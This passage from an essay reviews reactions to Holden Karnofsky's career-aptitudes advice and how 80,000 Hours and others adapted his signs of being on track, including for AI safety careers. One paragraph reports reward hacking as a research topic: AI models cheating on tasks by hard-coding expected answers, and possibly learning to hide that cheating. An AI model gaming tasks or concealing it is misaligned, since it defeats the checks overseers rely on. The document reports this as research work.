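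Max Daniel, another commenter, first took the main lesson to be that people should focus on conventional success, but after reading Zhang's figures he decided that this described his own view poorly. He proposed asking instead whether you are learning a lot and constantly working near the limit of your ability, and whether the people around you are so impressed that they can't immediately think of anyone better at some skill. A doctoral student who has a poor adviser, or who keeps repeating a narrow task they have already mastered, could pass every formal milestone and still answer no to both questions.

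The question about learning is a useful addition to Karnofsky's signs. People want to know whether they will keep getting better, and a promotion only shows how good they have been. The question also helps identify a bad workplace, since a talented person may stop learning there before anyone's opinion of them changes.

Zhang also objected to the long preparation that Karnofsky thought excellence required. Zhang thought many outstanding successes had come from short periods of extremely intense work. People had made fortunes in early cryptocurrency trading because they were talented, saw the opportunity and changed their lives to take it. During the pandemic, amateur forecasters and modelers had often done better than established experts. Much of the most important AI safety work seemed to come from fairly junior people. Zhang acknowledged exceptions, such as the mRNA vaccines, but expected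 a future crisis to reward capable people who would drop everything for work outside their specialty. On this view, the best preparation might be to practice on smaller emergencies, and years of steady progress in a competitive field could even make someone miss the larger crisis.

Karnofsky agreed that people can succeed quickly when a situation is new and neglected, but he was less sure that the most important situations would be like that. He expected many opportunities in a crisis to go to people who already held senior positions in AI labs or government, knew how to run large projects, had big audiences or had worked with large AI models for years. A generalist couldn't acquire any of these advantages at the last minute. He also didn't think dropping everything took much practice, though people do need to avoid becoming too attached to their current job. But where people could reach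 the top unusually quickly, he thought joining could be an excellent move.

Daniel's view was somewhere between theirs. The successful traders Daniel knew of had been world-class at something relevant, which they had clearly practiced a lot, even if it wasn't cryptocurrency trading. Daniel also considered the willingness to do something like fly repeatedly to Korea to exploit a trading opportunity a rare skill that people could improve. Zhang largely agreed.

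Their disagreement affects how long to wait for good signs. Two or three years is a small part of a forty-year career, and someone who spends them learning that they aren't a communicator still has time to try something else. If the decisive period is only five years away, those years are about half the time available. Zhang's approach is then more attractive, even though people who follow it will know less about where they fit.

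### Quitting, and not quitting soon enough

Daniel was blunter than Karnofsky about bad signs. Daniel wrote that when things aren't going well by the standards in the "On track?" sections, people should quit and try something else, even if they work at an organization that others consider "high-impact."

The last part seems right, because an organization's importance doesn't show that a particular employee is suited to the work. In the interview, Karnofsky described people who take a job because they have calculated that its impact is high, force themselves to do it, burn out and end up doing something they can stand. He wanted to spare them the wasted time. But a general rule of quitting at the first bad signs would also lead a scientist who narrowly missed a grant, or a capable employee with a terrible manager, to quit. Quitting makes more sense for someone who has clearly fallen short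 for a while in a place where other people are doing well.

One reader had the opposite problem, and thought the post had probably been "net-negative" for their life plans. About six months after reading it, they wrote that it had made them think they could carry on more or less as normal while paying slightly more attention to a few aptitudes. They now thought this was a bad plan, with little chance of getting AI alignment solved if many people adopted it, and that it was better to work out which skills the future needs and then build those. They thought the aptitude approach was reasonable advice for a large audience, since a community full of people whose long shots had failed wouldn't be much use in a crisis. But they believed an exceptional person should aim more directly at the goal and accept a high chance of failure. They also warned readers to be suspicious of career advice that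 told them to do what they were already planning to do.

That warning applies to much of Karnofsky's advice, since he often gives callers permission to do what they already wanted. The signs don't remove that risk, because a person can meet nearly all of them in a comfortable job that will never lead to anything important. But the reader also had doubts about the alternative, and suspected they were now investing too little in their long-term skills.

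Another reader, who was further into their career than many of the commenters, thought Karnofsky was "spot-on." They wrote that much of what people learn at work has nothing to do with the topic, such as how to get things done, deal with a boss and ask for help. A beginner whose request is refused may conclude that the other person wasn't willing, without realizing that they had asked badly. Someone who finds a problem impossible today might see four possible solutions after three more years of experience. This reader expected people's ability to contribute to grow massively over their first five to ten years, and thought they should consider a more impactful role when they stopped learning.

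This is a good defense of building skills before worrying about impact, but it makes the second premise harder to believe. If people improve that much in ways they can't foresee, some of those who look unpromising after a year are just inexperienced. They would do better to check whether they are improving than to compare themselves with colleagues who have five years' experience.

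## How career advisers have used and changed the signs

In the comments on Karnofsky's post, a reader asked 80,000 Hours how much its advice differed from his, and whether people should read his post instead of some of 80,000 Hours' own material. In a quick reply, a staff member agreed with the vast majority of what Karnofsky had written about which talents seem most useful to develop. They found it hard to tell which differences were disagreements and which were only differences in emphasis, but thought Karnofsky put more weight on personal fit, all else equal.

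The staff member also admitted that 80,000 Hours' own five career categories were too high-level and that its list of priority paths often overshadowed them. Karnofsky's list was more specific and came with practical advice on assessing fit, and the staff member could imagine adapting some of it.

In 2023, 80,000 Hours launched guides to eight skill sets. It said Karnofsky's post and discussions with him had partly inspired the focus on skills. It also thought many readers were underrating career capital and choosing jobs for their immediate impact. The guides cover most of his nine aptitudes, though 80,000 Hours treats founding an organization as part of organization building, community building as part of communication, and academia as part of research. It added engineering, experience with an emerging power such as China, and expertise in a top problem.

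### Research

80,000 Hours' *Research skills* borrows most clearly from Karnofsky, repeating his four milestones in nearly his own words and keeping his time limits for independent work. But the new and important points can now be about any field, so a cancer biologist could use the list. Formal reviews replace upvotes among the examples of feedback, and the people who agree should also feel they have learned something. Under these changes, Ruth's forty upvotes would count for less, while the climate scientist's message would count for about as much as before.

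80,000 Hours also left out Karnofsky's rule about when to start counting. Without that rule, someone who sets aside a year but avoids the work until May could count the year from May.

It made three larger additions. The first is to ask for feedback in a way that lets people say you aren't doing well. If Ruth asks the climate scientist "Did you like it?", he might say yes just to be polite. She could instead ask what would have to change before he'd advise her to do this full-time. Polite praise is as weak a sign as an ordinary raise, because nearly everyone gets it, whether or not they're a good fit.

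Second, 80,000 Hours says that trouble making progress may come from a particular research environment, and suggests trying several research jobs before giving up. This partly fills the gap Karnofsky left about bad signs, though 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many jobs are enough.

Third, academics should compare themselves with their whole field, because their immediate peers may be very different from average. The weakest doctoral student at a leading laboratory could still be ahead of most people in the discipline. The comparison may also make the best student in a weak department look less promising.

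Unlike Karnofsky, 80,000 Hours offers some evidence that early results predict later ones in research. It cites two economists who found that each extra point a mathematician had scored in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a high school contest, was associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.5% more citations. If those percentages compound, ten extra points would be associated with about 29% more publications and 55% more citations. But a contest score is very different from Karnofsky's milestones, and the comparison included only people good enough to compete. 80,000 Hours also thinks an academic record is much less informative than trying some research.

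### Government

80,000 Hours' *Policy and political skills* keeps Karnofsky's questions about advancement and sustainability, but warns that promotion in the U.S. Congress often depends less on ability than on timing and staff turnover. Promotions tend to come slowly in good offices because people stay, and may come quickly in bad ones because people keep leaving. A staffer who has spent three years in the same job in an excellent office may therefore be doing better than one who has been promoted twice in a bad office.

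This corrects Karnofsky's sign, because a whole institution is too large a unit for the comparison. 80,000 Hours' solution, like his, is to ask more experienced people. It also recommends "getting visibility", which means being someone officials invite to meetings and consult on decisions. It presents this as a way to advance, but visibility could also serve as a sign, and one that doesn't require anyone to quit first.

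To test fit, 80,000 Hours suggests talking to someone in the field, which might take a couple of hours, and then doing an internship for a couple of months. People will often have to take a job to find out, and be willing to switch after a year or more. This is close to Karnofsky's answer to Wiblin, which 80,000 Hours included in *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025), a compilation of career advice from its podcast.

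Another guest in the compilation, Sarah Eustis-Guthrie, who shut down the charity she had founded, recommends setting "reevaluation points" in advance. Until the next point, a person writes down any doubts and keeps working. A civil servant could apply this to Karnofsky's signs by deciding on the first day when to review them and what result would count as bad.

### Organizations and audiences

80,000 Hours' *Organisation building* lists nine signs, several with numbers, whereas Karnofsky gave no numbers. The signs include a promotion within two years, a manager's honest opinion that someone is in the top 10% of people they can imagine in the role, and the ability to multiply a superior's time by a factor of more than 2 to 20, depending on the job. For would-be founders, one sign is seed funding from a major grantmaker.

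The top-10% question is probably the most useful addition, since it requires a comparison that ordinary praise leaves out. The promotion sign has the same problem as in Congress, and a fast-growing company may promote nearly everybody. It isn't clear how anyone would measure a twentyfold gain in a superior's time. 80,000 Hours says that someone who misses these milestones might still be a good fit but have the wrong organization or boss.

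It is stricter with founders. Those who can get into a top incubator such as Y Combinator after six months to a year of work are probably on track. Those who can't should consider building the skills another way, or building different ones. Karnofsky gave founders no such cutoff. A selective incubator must turn away some capable founders, so a rejection is weaker evidence than an acceptance, especially for a nonprofit that would not have interested investors anyway.

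80,000 Hours' *Communicating ideas* has the most numbers. After two to four years, these results might be promising:

- 100,000 views on many of one's YouTube videos, or 100,000 likes per video on TikTok
- more than 1,000 podcast subscribers, and 3,000 downloads for a typical episode
- more than 5,000 newsletter subscribers
- 10,000 followers on Twitter
- work in more than two major publications

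80,000 Hours calls these guides "extremely rough". The blogger who attracted teenagers instead of policymakers would seem on track by these measures, although 80,000 Hours also says that a small, influential audience can be worth more than a large one. Someone writing for the hundred officials who handle a particular treaty will never have 5,000 relevant subscribers. A better sign for that person, also on the list, is connecting easily with the target audience and convincing at least some of them of new ideas.

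The guide also tells creators to compare the feedback they get with the feedback received by people who have spent a similar amount of time on their work. This makes it easier for beginners to see whether they are learning quickly. A comparison with well-known communicators would hide that, because they often practiced for years before anyone had heard of them.

The time limits have changed less than the signs.

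| Aptitude | Karnofsky in 2021 | 80,000 Hours' guides |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 1 year full-time, or 2–3 years at one day a week | The same |
| Government | About a year for a first reading | A year or more in a job before switching |
| Organization building | None given | A trial of 2–24 months; promotion within two years |
| Founding an organization | First couple of years | Six months to a year to get into a top incubator |
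| Communication | 2–3 years | 2–4 years |

The research milestones were still in place in October 2025. In 2026, 80,000 Hours' *The most useful skills for making a difference* still sent readers to the individual guides to test their fit, and told them to choose among the listed skills mainly on that basis, because each skill is so broad that differences in usefulness are probably minor, while a person's fit varies a lot. Karnofsky's view is similar, and it also applies only to a list of skills already chosen for their usefulness. If 80,000 Hours and Karnofsky did disagree about personal fit in 2021, little of that disagreement seems to remain.

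### Workshops, courses and comment threads

Other people used Karnofsky's aptitudes without his signs of being "on track". *Reflect on Your Career Aptitudes (Exercise)* describes a 45-to-60-minute session for students and early-career people at a conference of the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. The organizer called it "loosely inspired" by Karnofsky's post.

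Participants first spend ten minutes on the most important problems and the skills needed to solve them. They then imagine themselves in five years with those skills, and ask what would still be missing if a genie granted every skill they had listed. Next they write down what they are good at now. Finally, they choose skills to develop, small tests they could run within weeks, and people to ask for advice. The exercise reverses Karnofsky's order by starting with problems and working back to skills. It also ends before participants have tried anything, so the signs would not yet be useful.

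BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, had the post narrated for its AI Safety Fundamentals governance course. A guide to careers in technical alignment suggests that readers go through the aptitudes to see which ones they could become great at. Both introduced people entering the field to the post, but neither shows that anyone used the signs to make a decision.

A commenter who gives career advice wrote that they had grown more drawn to Karnofsky's approach as they did more advising. They found it easier to act on, and more robust when people are unsure which cause matters most. Another adviser agreed, and said that students can learn about their aptitudes from clubs, coursework and ordinary jobs. Both advisers reported that the advice is pleasant to give and use, but neither said what happened to their advisees.

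Two commenters wrote signs of their own. One proposed that a person is on track in negotiation if they don't find conflict stressful and can point to several cases where they helped find a solution that left some people better off and nobody worse off. Such a person also gets along with both sides when the two can't talk to each other, and can state each side's view well enough that its supporters would accept the description. The commenter put question marks throughout the proposal and told readers not to treat it as advice. Still, the last test is a good one, because a view's supporters are best placed to notice when it has been misstated.

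For teaching, the other commenter proposed four levels based on good feedback, first for explaining things informally, then for leading discussions, then for a workshop, and finally for a course or lecture series with more than 50 participants. Someone who reaches the last level is probably on track. The weakness of relying on feedback is that students can enjoy a course and learn little from it. The commenter listed measuring whether students are learning as a skill teachers should develop, but did not include it in the signs.

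### Testing fit in AI safety now

Karnofsky's view of AI safety had changed a lot by October 2025, when 80,000 Hours interviewed him for *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Around 2016, he recalled, people who wanted to help could theorize about how to align AI, raise awareness or build the community. They had to be self-driven and put up with not knowing whether any of it worked. Even at Open Philanthropy, praise for someone's work was mostly a matter of opinion.

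By 2025 Karnofsky saw a great deal of "well-scoped" work, with a clear goal and a way to tell whether someone has met it. One example is work on reward hacking, where an AI model cheats on a task, perhaps by writing an app with the expected answers typed into it. Developers can tell the model during training that cheating is fine, to avoid teaching it to cheat against instructions, and tell it the opposite once people are using it. Researchers can then check how often it still cheats. He acknowledged that the model may only have become better at hiding its cheating, but thought the models of the time were weak enough to limit this somewhat.

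This makes the signs for organization building and software engineering more relevant to AI safety. In 2021 someone might have had to collect good reviews at an accounting software firm and hope to move later. Karnofsky said many people can now join an organization, try what their manager asks, find out whether it worked and get a fair performance review. The four research milestones matter less to them, because they no longer have to manage a year of work alone. He also thought people who could found organizations had been in much greater demand five years earlier.

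Even a fair review can't show that the work makes AI safer. For example, an engineer can get a technique working and later learn that no company will use it. Karnofsky works at Anthropic, where his wife is a cofounder with a large financial stake, and he said his list covered only what he happened to know about. He also didn't promise that everyone who looked would find a job. Many organizations hire very selectively because they lack senior people to supervise beginners.

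Some researchers now recommend much shorter tests than Karnofsky's year. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Neel Nanda gives advice on entering his field, the study of what happens inside AI models. He allows at most a month for the basics, followed by practice projects of one to five days and then research sprints of one or two weeks, with the best sprints continuing as full projects. Four weeks on the basics, four five-day projects and two two-week sprints would take 12 weeks. He expects people who are unsure whether they want to do this work to learn far more from a weekend project than from reading and thinking about it.

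Nanda can suggest this because experiments in his field are cheap and give results quickly. There is no similarly quick experiment for a question like Ruth's about nuclear winter. After twelve weeks, it may also be clear that someone enjoys the work and finishes things, but not whether they have found anything new. The guide's timetable is closer to Karnofsky's 2022 steps, which include a free day and four free weeks, than to his 2021 time limits. But nothing in it clearly comes from him, since advice to start small is common enough that people could arrive at it independently.

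80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* has tests that take no time, because they rely on what a person has already done. A strong software engineer could apply immediately to contribute to experiments, even without a background in machine learning. Someone who could get into a top-ten machine learning Ph.D. program is on track to lead research, and someone with a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science will probably suit theoretical work. These tests are all based on conventional credentials or something close to them, so they are little help in assessing someone who hasn't had the chance to earn them.

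*How to be an AI safety research engineer* recommends degrees less strongly because they take a long time, though they help in competitive hiring. It suggests that starting a Ph.D. is sometimes worthwhile even without finishing it, and that students who get the chance to do research at a lab should take it, as Karnofsky had expected some to do.

Advisers and employers disagree more about public work. In a survey of almost 40 AI safety organizations, 80,000 Hours found strong support for applicants publishing their projects and writing, which gives employers some evidence of what a person can do. But *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) is skeptical of the advice to write publicly, and Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, agreed in the comments. A blog post probably reveals more about a researcher than about someone applying to run an office.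 Karnofsky makes a similar distinction, asking researchers for written work and organization builders for references.

Fast progress in a new field can also be a misleading sign of aptitude. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his early success was mostly luck. He had entered his field while it was tiny and exciting, and people who do that can very quickly become some of its most experienced members. Someone who leads a team after two years in AI safety may be exceptional, or may have joined when few other people were available to lead it.

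### How long people can afford to wait

80,000 Hours argued when it launched the skill guides in 2023 that career capital mattered even for urgent problems, and that when someone expects advanced AI shouldn't much affect whether they do a machine learning Ph.D. By May 2026 its cofounder Benjamin Todd gave more weight to timing. He told Qureshi (2026) that some well-calibrated forecasters saw about a 10% chance that AI research would begin to automate itself that year. Jack Clark of Anthropic had put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at 60%.

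If someone starts testing their fit in December 2026, a full-time year of research ends in December 2027, but the one-day-a-week version ends between December 2028 and December 2029. The two to four years for building an audience end between December 2028 and December 2030. If Clark is right, the slower tests may finish after the period in which the person most hoped to contribute, which is a reason to look for earlier evidence, even if it is weaker.

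Todd described three scenarios, from AI that can outperform people at most tasks by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He doesn't think everyone should plan for the earliest date, and said that timing should depend on career stage as well as urgency. A new graduate has much less influence to use than a senior official, and presumably gains more from a few years of learning.

He also thinks people can often move into work on AI risk within months. His plan is to learn the basics, choose a type of role, talk to people at target organizations, apply widely and build a project to show employers. He suggests asking those organizations what to do in the next three months to become the best candidate. A beginner could measure their progress against the answers, which would be much more specific than Karnofsky's signs but tied to a particular employer.

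Three months is usually enough time to apply an existing skill in a new field, but not to learn a new skill. Todd said that organizations working on AI needed people for operations, accounting, hiring and communications, and someone who has run a hospital's finances for eight years could quickly start doing some of that work. An 80,000 Hours adviser thinks people from many backgrounds can move into AI safety in three months, but tells those without relevant experience that they may first need a year in a job outside the field. This fits Karnofsky's claim that aptitudes carry over from one cause to another, and it means that building skills slowly can still make sense despite rapid AI progress.

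It does make the choice of skill harder. Todd advised Qureshi to favor skills that will be hard for AI to automate fully, such as messy judgment calls and dealing with people, and skills that make AI more useful. He said engineers who review AI-written code had become busier and more valuable. Karnofsky's signs don't distinguish these skills from ones that are about to lose their value. A software engineer who gets glowing reviews for writing routine code has weaker evidence about the next five years than a colleague who is praised for judging which code to accept.
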